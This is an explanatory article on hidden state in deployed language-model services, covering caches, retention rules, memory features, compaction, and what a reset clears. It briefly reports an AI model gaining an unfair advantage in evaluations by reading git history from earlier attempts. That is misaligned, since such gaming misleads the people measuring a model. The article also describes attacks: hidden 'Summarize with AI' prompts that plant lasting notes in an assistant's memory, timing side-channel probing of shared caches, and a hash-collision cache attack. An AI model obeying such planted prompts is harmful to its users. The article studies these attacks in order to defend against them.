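# Hidden State in Deployed Language Model Systems and What a Reset Should Guarantee

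## What is state in a language model service, and why would anyone want to reset it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a large body of writing sets the numbers inside it, called weights, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the trained model as a service. People use it through chat applications, and developers use it through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, but the data held by the surrounding software changes constantly as that software stores conversations, saves computation for reuse, looks up documents and writes logs.

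State is anything an earlier interaction leaves behind that can affect a later one, or that somebody can read during or after a later one. A reset is an operation meant to remove the effects of earlier interactions from a stated set of places. The goal is a clean slate, meaning that later behaviour no longer depends on what came before, within a stated scope and tolerance. Users attempt a reset when they delete a chat, security teams after an attack, and researchers before each run of a test.

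How well a reset works depends on where the state was, and people have poor intuitions about this. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) pairs the opposite beliefs that models remember everything about their users and that they remember nothing. Lin attributes both to confusing what a model learned in training, what is in its current input, and what the product stores elsewhere.

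### One call, and the service around it

A model reads and writes tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one, usually with some randomness, and the procedure repeats with the new token added until the answer is complete. If one fixes the decoding rule, the whole call is a function:

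*y* = *f*(*θ*, *x*, *r*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *x* for the input tokens, *r* for the random seed and *y* for the answer. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can handle. An earlier conversation can affect *y* only if somebody copies it into *x* or trains it into *θ*, so the claim that "the model is stateless" is true if "the model" means *f*.

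A service does more than evaluate *f*. Write *u*ₜ for what the user types on turn *t*, and *S*ₜ for everything the service holds at that moment. Then, roughly:

*x*ₜ = *g*(*u*ₜ, *S*ₜ)
*y*ₜ = *f*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)
*S*ₜ₊₁ = *h*(*S*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

Here *g* is the code that assembles the prompt, and *h* covers everything that writes to storage. The middle line is still stateless, but the other two form a loop, so a remark on turn 3 can affect the answer on turn 300. If *S* mixes material from several customers, the remark can also affect another customer's answer.

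Current products keep *θ* fixed by convention. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research designs, such as Titans, that update some parameters during use. In a service built on one of these designs, the model itself could hold state from a conversation.

In vendors' documentation, "stateless" usually means only that the caller must send the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* uses the word this way, then describes an exception, a trial feature called message threads, in which the server keeps the conversation for a short while. OpenAI's guide to conversation state calls each text generation request "independent and stateless" and on the same page recommends the Responses API "because it's stateful". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that the company's coding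 tool Codex resends its full history to keep requests "fully stateless", while the same design relies on the server having saved its computation for the earlier part of the prompt. These are true statements about who supplies the conversation history, but they do not guarantee that the provider has stored nothing.

### Following one message

Suppose a woman tells a travel assistant that she needs a quiet hotel near the clinic in Lyon where her treatment starts on 12 March. The assistant is an agent, a program that calls a model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as searches or commands. The stack is everything involved in serving her, from the app to the graphics processors (GPUs), and a carrier is any place in the stack that can hold state. Her requests form a session, a series of requests that the service treats as one conversation or job.

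Her message may first be stored on her own device. Claude Code, a coding agent, stores session transcripts in plain text on the user's machine, according to Anthropic, and a travel app could do the same. The application server then writes her message to a conversation database and very likely to a request log. To find useful background, the server computes an embedding of the message, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with those in a vector database, which represent documents and perhaps facts saved from her earlier chats. It adds the matching texts to the prompt, along with the instructions, the tool descriptions and the earlier turns.

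The developer who built the app cannot see all of that prompt. As the programmer Ronacher (2025), in *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem*, points out, the provider adds role markers, tool definitions and sometimes the output of tools it ran itself. Some of this material comes back only as an encrypted block that the caller must return on the next turn. Two terms help here. Declared state is state that the operator lists as an input to a given answer; hidden state can affect the answer, or somebody can recover it, although the operator has not declared it. (In work on neural networks "hidden state" means a network's internal activations, which is a different thing.)

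The prompt now reaches the inference server, the software that runs the model and sends tokens back. The server computes key and value vectors for each token and stores them in a KV cache so that later steps can use them without recomputing them. If the server keeps the vectors after the request ends, to reuse them when another request begins with the same tokens, the cache is called a prefix cache.

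If the model first requests a web search, the query, including its mention of the clinic, goes to a search company that keeps its own logs. The operator also has a good reason to save the results. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that in one production search application 27% of the distinct queries recurred and accounted for 67.3% of all search calls. Caching the results would avoid many of these repeated searches, but it could also let one customer's query fill a cache entry that another customer's query reads. If the agent runs code to compare prices, the files it writes stay in a container, an isolated workspace on a server.

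After the answer is sent, the provider may store it and put a copy in an abuse-monitoring log. The application may extract a fact for its memory ("treatment in Lyon, March"). If the conversation grows too long for the context window, the system performs compaction, in which a model writes a short summary to replace the earlier turns. Such facts, summaries and embeddings are derived records, since the system made them from earlier material. With the right permission, the conversation may also become part of a training dataset.

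An agent that takes actions leaves behind more than text. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count task lists, permissions, login credentials and triggers for future action as state. They also trace commitments outside the system, such as a calendar reminder or a half-finished purchase, which matter later even though nobody would call them memories. State also persists while a session is paused. In production data covering 178,799 sessions in a single day, Chang and colleagues saw sessions wait minutes to hours between steps with their conversation, tools and files still live.

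### An inventory, with lifetimes

OpenAI publishes retention periods for each API endpoint (an address that accepts one kind of request). Its figures below and those in Anthropic's *API and data retention* date from November 2026. "Customer" means the developer or organisation that uses the API, who is often not the person typing.

| Carrier | What it holds | Typical lifetime | Who can clear it |
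|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Whatever training wrote into them | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model | Model developer |
| Prompt | Instructions, earlier turns, retrieved text | One call | Whoever assembles it |
| KV and prefix caches | Key and value vectors for earlier tokens | OpenAI: up to 24 hours. Anthropic: the cache's set lifetime | Provider, through expiry |
| Conversations on the server | Messages, tool calls, tool outputs | OpenAI: responses at least 30 days by default, conversation objects until deletion. Anthropic: threads at most 1 hour after last use | Customer, or expiry |
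| Memories and summaries | Extracted facts, condensed history | Set by the application | Application operator; the user, if the app allows it |
| Files and vector stores | Documents and their embeddings | Until deletion or a chosen expiry date | Customer |
| Code containers | Files an agent wrote | OpenAI: until expiry or deletion. Anthropic: up to 30 days | Customer, or expiry |
| Tool-result caches | Search results, fetched pages | Set by the operator | Operator |
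| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, responses, classifier outputs | OpenAI: normally up to 30 days. Anthropic: flagged material up to 2 years | Provider |
| Transcripts on a device | Whole sessions | Set by the application | Device owner |
| Outside services | Queries, bookings, messages | Their own policies | Their owners |
| Training data | Conversations that users allowed | Anthropic: 5 years for consumer Claude Code data | Provider |

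The differences within one provider are as large as those between providers. The table below groups OpenAI's main endpoints by behaviour. Its last column covers zero data retention, a contract term under which a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing, subject to listed exceptions.

| OpenAI endpoint | Abuse log | Other stored state | Eligible for zero data retention |
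|---|---|---|---|
| Chat completions | 30 days | Cached tensors up to 24 hours; audio output 1 hour | Yes, with limits |
| Responses | 30 days | At least 30 days by default; cached tensors and audio as above | Yes, with limits |
| Conversations, ChatKit threads | Until deletion | Until deletion | No |
| Assistants, their threads, vector stores | 30 days | Until deletion, then 30 days more | No |
| Files, batches, fine-tuning jobs, evals, agents | 30 days | Until deletion | No |
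| Image generation and editing | 30 days | None | Yes, with limits |
| Embeddings, speech output, realtime audio | 30 days | None | Yes |
| Transcription, translation, moderation | None | None | Yes |

The tensors in the second table are the key and value vectors of the prefix cache, which OpenAI encrypts and stores on the GPU machines. The Responses endpoint keeps responses for at least 30 days by default, although OpenAI's own table lists its stored state as "None" and gives this default as the first exception. A customer can avoid this by setting the "store" parameter to false. Even then, background requests are stored on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer can collect the result.

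Zero data retention still allows some data to be stored. The 24-hour tensor cache is listed among the limits on eligible endpoints, and ineligible endpoints may still store data for customers who have the contract. Anthropic's API likewise does not block features outside the arrangement, so a file that a customer uploads is not covered. State can also be split between the customer and the provider. Bolin notes that customers under zero data retention hold the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form while OpenAI keeps the decryption key, so neither can read the reasoning from its own disk alone.

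### What state can do

The most obvious effect of state is to change a model's answers. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) compared agents with and without a store of personal memories. Agents without the store failed tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whatever the facts, 19.3% of the time on average, while the rate for agents with it was roughly 37.5% to 44.9%. Memories also leaked into unrelated tasks and biased the parameters that agents passed to tools. This comparison measures how strongly a carrier can influence an agent while in use, but not how much of that influence would remain after the carrier was deleted.

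State can also affect how long an answer takes or how much computation it needs without changing its words. If a server has already processed the start of a prompt and cached the result, it skips that work. Bolin writes that over a long session, cache hits make the computation needed to run the model grow linearly instead of quadratically. Someone who times the responses could learn that an earlier request began the same way, provided the two requests can share a cache.

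Other state has no effect until somebody reads it. A plain-text transcript on a laptop may never influence another answer, but an intruder who gets into the laptop next year could still read it. Organisations may keep such records for a long time. For example, Anthropic stores the transcripts of local sessions available through its Compliance API, a tool for administrators, for six years by default.

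These effects can occur separately. If the traveller's assistant loses its note about the clinic, it will stop mentioning the clinic, but the abuse log will be as readable as before.

### Why people reset

The traveller who deletes her chat wants privacy, so that no employee, hacker or later owner of her laptop learns about the treatment. That goal doesn't depend on whether her future hotel suggestions change. Her deletion has to reach every readable copy, and it may not take effect immediately. For example, OpenAI removes objects made with its Assistants API from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them.

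Recovering from an attack requires a different kind of reset. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the assistant a prepared prompt meant to plant a lasting note in its memory, for example to recommend that company first. Microsoft identified over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, but this count doesn't show how many changed an assistant's memory. If an attempt works, clearing that day's chat may leave the note in place. Whoever cleans up wants to remove the note and anything the assistant derived from it, but keep the logs, because they show when the note arrived and what it affected.

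Researchers reset a system so that one test does not affect the next. They usually run a task several times, and the statistics mean little if one attempt can influence another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a record of changes to code, from previous attempts. Leftover files and exhausted memory can also make several attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. The article recommends starting each attempt in a clean environment. Researchers may still keep every transcript, provided no later attempt can read one.

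Starting a fresh container does not erase what earlier runs left on the open web, though. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays another observation from Anthropic. Some commercial websites turn search queries into lasting public pages, so agents in repeated test runs left fragments of their search for an answer where later agents could find them.

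## What do prompt caches keep, and can they change an answer?

The prefix cache is the carrier of hidden state closest to the model. When it works correctly and matches only identical text, it saves time and money without changing the answers, as providers say. However, some caches also match text that is not identical, and others have served vectors computed with weights the operator had already replaced.

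### Keys, values and the two phases of an answer

Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers stacked on one another. In each layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The attention step then gives token *i* a weighted average of the values up to and including its own:

*o*ᵢ = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ over all *j* ≤ *i*, with *a*ᵢⱼ proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

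Here *d* is the dimension of a key vector, and the weights *a*ᵢⱼ sum to 1. Because the sum stops at *i*, a later token cannot change the key or value of an earlier one, so the server can compute both once and keep them.

Above the first layer, each token's key and value depend on the earlier text, because the model computes them from the output of the layer below, where attention has already mixed that text in. In the traveller's message, these vectors for "March" depend on the preceding words "clinic" and "Lyon".

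The server produces an answer in two phases. During prefill, it computes keys and values for every token in the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it adds one token at a time and computes keys and values only for the new one. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that without stored keys and values, the work for each decoding step would grow with the square of the text's length instead of linearly.

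A prefix cache lets a later request skip most of the prefill. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) reports a test on one GPU in which the first token took 149.6 milliseconds to arrive when a 2,119-token prefix was new and 32.8 milliseconds when the server had cached it.

### Why caches leave the GPU

The size of the cache follows from the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

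The 2 counts one key and one value. A head is one of several attention computations that run side by side in a layer, and the head dimension is the length *d* of its vectors. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally uses 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

At that rate, 10,000 tokens need about 3.3 GB, although the text itself would fit in about 40 kilobytes. The formula also gives the same figure as Ozeri and Harnik's *Inside vLLM's New KV Offloading Connector* for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 layers, that model needs 131,072 bytes per token, or 2 MB for 16 tokens.

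An H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, enough for 24 such conversations if it held nothing else. The weights of the 70B model need about 140 GB, so operators spread the model over several GPUs, and can still run short of memory. The server must then either discard vectors and repeat the prefill later, or move the vectors to larger storage.

Ozeri and Harnik moved the cached vectors to the machine's ordinary memory. Loading them from there produced the first token 2 to 22 times sooner than recomputing them, depending on the prompt's length. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, moved its caches to disk after a new model design made the vectors much smaller. The open-source cache software LMCache can also write to remote stores such as Redis and S3, according to SemiAnalysis' *LMCache*. Such stores are more attractive for agents, which resend a long, mostly unchanged history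 at every step. Qiao, Le and colleagues report in *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake* that a store shared between machines cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 46 on realistic agent workloads.

These moves also separate the cache from the program that filled it. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source inference server, describes an external cache service called PegaFlow. It runs as its own process and combines ordinary memory, remote memory and disk. The cache survives when the inference server stops, and vLLM lists faster startup among the benefits. An operator who restarts the server to clear its state may therefore get the old cache back.

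### How a server finds an old prefix

To reuse vectors, the server must recognise that a new prompt begins like an old one. vLLM divides the tokens into blocks, 16 tokens each by default, and gives each full block a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, each hash also covers the previous one:

*h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, *B*ⱼ, *e*ⱼ)

*H* is the hash function, *B*ⱼ the tokens in block *j*, and *e*ⱼ anything else that must distinguish the block. A match on the fifth block's hash therefore means that all five blocks match. If two prompts share their first 40 tokens, the server reuses two blocks, or 32 tokens, and computes the rest.

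*e*ⱼ is necessary, for example, when prompts contain images. vLLM represents an image as a run of identical placeholder tokens, so two prompts with different images can contain the same tokens. Without a hash of the image itself, the server could reuse the vectors for the wrong image.

When a request ends, vLLM marks its blocks as free but leaves their hashes in the index, where a later request can find them. When it needs room, it evicts the least recently used free block by removing its hash, then writes new vectors over the old ones. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, vLLM has no setting that makes a prefix expire after a given time. If so, an old prompt's vectors could remain on a server with little traffic until somebody resets or restarts it.

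Removing a hash leaves the vectors in memory until the server overwrites them. Until then they are residue, meaning information that somebody can still recover after the system has reported a deletion. Ordinary requests cannot reach them, but they matter for privacy if an intruder can read the machine's memory.

### How long hosted services keep a prefix

OpenAI, Anthropic (in *Prompt caching*) and DeepSeek state how long their own services keep cached prompts, and Microsoft states this for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. Chu and colleagues give Gemini's default cache lifetime, which dates from 2025.

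| Service | Default lifetime | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes | At least 12 hours |
| OpenAI, earlier models that offer both settings | Typically about 30 minutes, up to 24 hours | Typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, up to 1 hour; the default under zero data retention |
| Azure, GPT-5.4 and older | Typically 5 to 10 minutes without use, at most 1 hour after last use | Up to 24 hours on some models |
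| Azure, newer models | Up to 24 hours | None |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes, renewed by each use | 1 hour |
| Google Gemini, explicit caches | 1 hour | Developer's choice |
| DeepSeek | A few hours to a few days after last use | — |

Some of these figures are minimums and others are maximums. OpenAI warns that its "12h" setting "does not set a deletion deadline" and that it may keep entries longer. The setting indicates how long customers can expect the discount for cached tokens. Anyone who wants the data deleted needs to know the maximum, which is the 24-hour limit in OpenAI's retention rules and the one-hour limit for Azure's in-memory caches.

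Anthropic renews a cache entry's lifetime whenever a request reads it, so instructions sent every minute could stay cached indefinitely. The lifetime runs from the start of the request, so with a five-minute lifetime, an answer that takes four minutes leaves about one minute for the next request to reuse the prefix.

Customers have limited control over prompt caching. On OpenAI's newer models, developers can avoid it by choosing explicit mode and marking nothing to cache. Anthropic requires developers to opt in on its Messages API but always caches in its Managed Agents product. Google's *Context caching* describes implicit caching, which is on by default for Gemini 2.5 models, and explicit caches, whose lifetime developers can set. Azure offers no way to opt out. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tells customers that they cannot clear caches manually and must wait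 for them to expire.

If the traveller deletes her chat, the app can erase its text at once, while the provider's cached vectors remain until they expire. The vectors are not readable text, but they offer limited protection if they are unencrypted. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which an attacker who can read unencrypted vectors reconstructs the prompt from them.

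### When the cache should not matter, and when it does

In the notation of the previous section, a cached prefix is a partial result of *f*(*θ*, *x*, *r*) that depends only on the weights and the first tokens of *x*. Reusing it saves computation without changing the function. The model still processes the rest of the prompt and computes the answer, including any random choices. Microsoft and vLLM both state that prefix caching leaves the output unchanged. This reasoning supports their claim, except for small rounding differences that a later section discusses.

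The argument assumes that the server matches the same tokens, after the same earlier text, under the same weights. The tokens may differ if there is a hash collision, in which two different texts have the same hash. vLLM once used Python's built-in hash function, which became more predictable in Python 3.12. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could look for a different text with the same hash and send it first. The server would then answer the victim's prompt using vectors from the attacker's text.

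*CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records this flaw and its repair in vLLM 0.7.2. OSV, another vulnerability database, rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), because the attack is difficult and offers limited influence over answers. Since version 0.11, vLLM has defaulted to SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed to make collisions impractical to find. Operators can still choose a faster function without that protection, but the vLLM project warns that a collision could then leak private information between customers.

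Some designs deliberately reuse a passage's vectors even when the text before it has changed. A search assistant may put the same article into thousands of prompts, each time after different text, so an exact prefix match is rare. CacheBlend reuses the article's vectors anyway and recomputes the 15% of tokens whose vectors differ most in the new context. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of reuse with passages whose vectors they had computed after a related but different passage. Accuracy dropped noticeably when they recomputed nothing, but was close to the accuracy of full computation when they recomputed a quarter of the tokens.

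Individual answers can differ even when average accuracy is similar. The reused vectors still depend partly on whatever text preceded the article in the earlier prompt. That text is hidden state unless the operator declares it as an input.

A semantic cache can return an answer without running the model. It stores finished answers with embeddings of the questions and returns an old answer when a new question is similar enough. If another customer asks for a quiet hotel near the same clinic on 12 May and the similarity threshold is loose, he could receive the answer written for the woman, including her dates in March. Other caches return a stored answer only when the whole prompt is identical. They can still spoil a test, because a researcher who runs one task ten times might record the same attempt ten times. Addagada places such caches in applications and gateways, so clearing the inference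 server would not clear them.

### Vectors that outlast their text

When a long task fills the context window, earlier text can be removed to make room. In ordinary compaction, the system replaces that text with a summary in a new prompt, and the server computes new vectors from the first changed token onward. Information from the removed text then remains only in the words of the summary.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a method that also keeps some of the old vectors. They trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The server then deletes the block's vectors but keeps the memento's, which it computed while the model still had access to the block.

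To test whether the kept vectors matter, the researchers gave the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. In normal operation it solved 66.1% of them on average. When the server instead discarded its vectors after each memento and recomputed them from the prompt and the mementos alone, accuracy fell to 50.8%. The second figure comes from only 8 attempts per problem, against 64 for the first, but the gap is large. The vectors evidently held useful information that the words of the mementos lacked.

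In a further experiment, the researchers planted a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the digits from stored vectors. The memento for that block didn't mention the passcode, but the probe predicted 60% to 70% of the digits from its vectors. The model wrote the next memento after the server had deleted the block, so information about the passcode could reach it only through the vectors of earlier mementos. The probe still recovered 26.7% of the digits from this memento in the 8-billion-parameter model and 23.0% in a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with 10% by chance. It did no better than chance on a memento written before the passcode appeared.

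This is a weak leak. If its errors on the five digits were independent, a probe with 26.7% accuracy per digit would get the whole code right about once in 700 tries, compared with once in 100,000 by guessing. The probe also needed direct access to the vectors and thousands of training examples, and the experiment did not test whether a user could obtain the passcode by talking to the model. But the effect may be hard to remove by training. In a small model built for the purpose, traces lasted up to seven further blocks, and their strength stayed constant as training improved the model's performance.

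A thorough reset therefore has to discard the deleted text's vectors and every vector computed after them, then recompute from the text that remains. The same requirement applies to cropping a cache back to an earlier point.

### Weight updates and vLLM's clear command

Changing a model's weights makes every cached vector out of date, and an answer that combines old vectors with new weights matches neither version of the model. Most services change their weights only occasionally, but reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts, changes them repeatedly.

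vLLM provides a command for emptying the prefix cache, `/reset_prefix_cache`. By default it clears only the server's local cache, and the caller must add `reset_external=true` to clear an external store. According to vLLM's documentation, the web server does not check whether the reset succeeded. The accompanying code sends back the standard code for success once the call returns. The lower-level function does return true or false, as vLLM documents elsewhere, but the web command ignores the result.

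*Support KV connector cache reset via /reset_prefix_cache* (ptovam, 2025) added the external option for benchmarking and testing. It is pull request 27170, a proposed code change that other developers review. A server can use several external stores together, and some have no clearing function. A reviewer suggested counting the combined reset as successful if every store with such a function had cleared its data. ptovam objected that this could confuse users who did not know the details, but then accepted the rule. A reset can therefore count as successful while a store without a clearing function still holds all its entries.

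In May 2026 another contributor, aoshen02, found a related gap in the command that pauses generation. *Reset KV connector cache in pause_generation cascade* (pull request 42695) explained that, with the `clear_cache` option on, the command emptied the local cache but left old entries in external stores. After a weight update, a new request could match one of those entries without warning. aoshen02 soon replaced this proposal with a broader one, *Wire reset_cache cascade end-to-end* (2026), which the project merged on 27 May.

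vLLM sends vectors to the external store through a queue, so a write that began before the reset could finish afterwards and put old data back. The broader change also makes vLLM wait for the queue to empty before clearing the store. However, it checks the queue of only one worker process, and the operator must pause the server first. aoshen02 estimates that the other workers usually need less than a millisecond to finish.

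Some stores still had no clearing function months later. *Rollout KV Cache Offload via Mooncake-Store*, updated in October 2026, documents the problem in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library. With vLLM versions 0.29 and 0.31, a reset silently failed to clear two kinds of external store, which kept serving vectors from the old weights. With SGLang, another inference server, verl's reset also does not clear one kind of external store.

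verl's alternative is a salt, an extra value that goes into the block hashes. It builds the salt from an identifier for the training run and the number of the training step. After each update, new requests carry a new salt and cannot match older entries. This protects later answers even if the store cannot delete anything, and it avoids wiping a store that other servers are still using. The old vectors remain readable until the store evicts them, so the method suits independent tests better than it suits private data.

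### Keeping customers apart

Salts can also separate one customer's cache entries from another's. If customers share a prefix cache, an attacker can use the timing effect described earlier to test guesses about somebody's prompt. Chu and colleagues list one published attack that succeeded 89% of the time and needed about 113 requests per token. The outside tests discussed later can check which providers expose customers to this.

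Large blocks make free text much harder to reconstruct, since the attacker must guess 16 tokens correctly before seeing any difference. Addagada points out that large blocks do not help when prompts follow a known template. An attacker who knows every word except an account number can test one candidate number per request.

vLLM lets the caller supply a salt that goes into the first block's hash and, through the chain, changes all the later ones. Only requests with the same salt can share blocks. Addagada computes each customer's salt from the customer's identity and a secret on the server, so that nobody can work out another customer's salt.

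Hosted services keep separate caches for larger groups, such as subscriptions on Azure and organisations on Moonshot AI. But the provider treats the travel app as a single customer, so this alone does not separate the woman from the app's other users. OpenAI lets the developer give each user a different `prompt_cache_key`, which helps prevent users from probing one another's prompts. Researchers could also give each test run its own key so that one run does not speed up the next.

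Separating caches slows responses because the server must repeat work that customers could have shared. Chu and colleagues found that isolating every user increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama 2 13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for the 70B version. The delay depends on how much the prompts have in common. In a dataset of multi-turn chats, the reuse rate was 31.5% within users and 9.5% between users. In a set of task prompts, it was zero within users and 63.1% between users.

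Sharing only text that contains nothing sensitive can reduce the delay caused by full isolation. SafeKV, a system by Chu and colleagues, keeps each new block private until a detector has checked its text in the background. The detector uses pattern rules first, then a small classifier, and a large model for unclear cases. If a shared block later receives a suspicious burst of requests, SafeKV makes it private again. SafeKV reduced the delay caused by full isolation by up to 40.58%.

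Wu and colleagues' CachePrune excludes individual sensitive tokens and shares stretches of the remaining text. Across three datasets, it produced the first token 2.4 to 4.5 times sooner than a server without sharing. Its strictest detector took up to 8 seconds on texts of about 30,000 tokens, but it ran only after the answer was sent. In a simulated attack, none of the tokens the detector marked as sensitive leaked directly, but attackers could still infer 2.2% of those tokens exactly from the surrounding text. Tokens the detector missed remained exposed.

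CachePrune also reuses vectors when the earlier text is different, so it has the problem described above. The model may have computed the vectors for a harmless sentence after processing an account number, and the MEMENTO experiment suggests that such vectors could retain some of the digits. CachePrune reduces this risk by choosing stretches of text that depend little on their surroundings and recomputing a quarter of the tokens. But Wu and colleagues' main attack model covers only an attacker who learns whether a guess matched the cache, so it doesn't address whether another user's answer could reveal the number.

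Addagada proposes leaving the shared instructions at the start of a prompt unsalted and adding the salt where the customer's own text begins. The shared blocks come before any private text, so their vectors cannot carry information from it, and the server still reuses only exact prefixes. Addagada estimates that this would preserve about 93% of the time saved by full sharing for a prompt with 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens, and about 63% with 1,500 shared tokens. Neither figure comes from a working implementation. vLLM applies its salt from the first block, and the operator would have to tell the server where the private text starts.

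## What remains in memories and summaries after a user deletes something?

Vendors build memory features to change the model's answers, whereas a prefix cache leaves them unchanged when it works correctly. If the traveller mentions her clinic on Monday, the assistant may write a note about it and add the note to a prompt on Friday. By then the fact can be in the original chat, the note, a summary, and replies the model wrote with her message in its prompt. Users can delete some of these separately, but deleting one often leaves the others in place.

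### How memory features write and read

A typical memory feature uses a model to pick out facts that look useful, such as "travels to Lyon in March". The software merges each fact with those already stored, so a new home town replaces the old one. It may also write a short summary of every session. When the user starts another chat, the software either loads a standing profile into the prompt or retrieves the stored items most similar to the new question.

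In ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, the model wrote notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a background process, added a year later, that draws on many past chats and needs no such cue. A stronger version, which began to reach users in June 2026, also rewrites old entries as time passes. For example, once a planned trip to Singapore is over, the note is changed to describe it as a past trip.

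Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats that the software refreshed every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced in August 2026 that Claude now writes short topic files during the chat instead.

The change matters for deletion. Let *C* be the stored chats, *M* the memory and *w* the process that writes it. A system can rebuild its memory from all the chats, or update it with each new chat *c*:

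rebuild: *M* = *w*(*C*)
update: *M*ₜ₊₁ = *w*(*M*ₜ, *c*ₜ)

If the user deletes a chat and the system rebuilds its memory, the new memory can contain only what the remaining chats support. If the system only updates its existing memory, deleting the chat changes *C* but not *M*. To remove that chat's contribution, the operator needs lineage, a record of which items the system used to make each derived record.

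### Compaction and stored conversations

Compaction is also a form of updating. Each time the context window fills again, the model condenses the old summary and the newer turns into a new summary, so a detail from the first hour can pass through several summaries. If the traveller deletes the message that named her clinic, the latest summary may still contain the name, which may then carry over into the next one.

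Dropping old messages without summarising them can also leave some of their information behind. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gave a small OpenAI model only the last five messages of a conversation. By the last question, those five no longer included the user's first message, which stated where the user lived. They did include an earlier reply that drew on it, and the model's answer revealed the location.

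Shortening a summary does not reliably remove a detail, and how much survives depends heavily on which model writes the summary. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in 500 chat histories, then questioned the assistant to try to recover them. Some questions asked for the code directly, some asked what the assistant recalled about the user, and others posed as a developer's debugging command. When the system ran Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and stored messages word for word, the attempts recovered 73% of the codes on average. Storing only key facts cut this to 29%, and storing one-sentence summaries cut it only slightly further, to 27%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the three figures were 70%, 28% and 2%.

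The original turns may also remain on the server, because compaction changes what goes into the prompt and doesn't necessarily delete stored data. ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user or a workspace policy deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic keeps chats in its business products so that customers can continue them, but normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days.

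### What the deletion buttons do

For most Claude users, deleting a conversation no longer deletes the memories made from it. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that the user has to delete those memory entries individually. A small number of organisations still have the older design, in which deleting a conversation removes it from the summary within 24 hours.

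The table compares the main options. The entries for Copilot, and for single prompts in Gemini, come from Ohrimenko's account.

| Product | What a user can delete | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Whole chats, saved memories, the memory summary, files | After a chat: saved memories and separately saved files. After a memory: mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Claude | Whole chats, memory topics, all memory at once | After a chat: memory entries made from it. After a memory: the chat itself, which Claude can search on paid plans |
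| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Whole chats, saved memories | After a memory: the chat in which the user gave the fact |
| Gemini | Single prompts, chats, periods of activity, saved information | After a prompt: later replies that used it. After a chat: public links to it, and any custom assistant the user chatted with |

Deleted chats also take time to leave the provider's servers. ChatGPT and Claude remove them from the user's history immediately and from back-end storage within 30 days, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI makes exceptions for security, for legal obligations and for chats it has already separated from the user's account.

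A user may have to delete a fact from several places to remove it from ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then to check the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" deletes none of these. Turning memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. The user can't confirm that a fact is gone by reading the memory summary, because the summary can omit details that ChatGPT still uses.

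Google lets users delete Gemini activity item by item, by date or all at once, and by default it deletes activity older than 18 months. Its deletion instructions do not cover what happens to details Gemini has picked up from a past chat when that chat is deleted. Information that users explicitly ask Gemini to save has its own list and delete button, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* shows.

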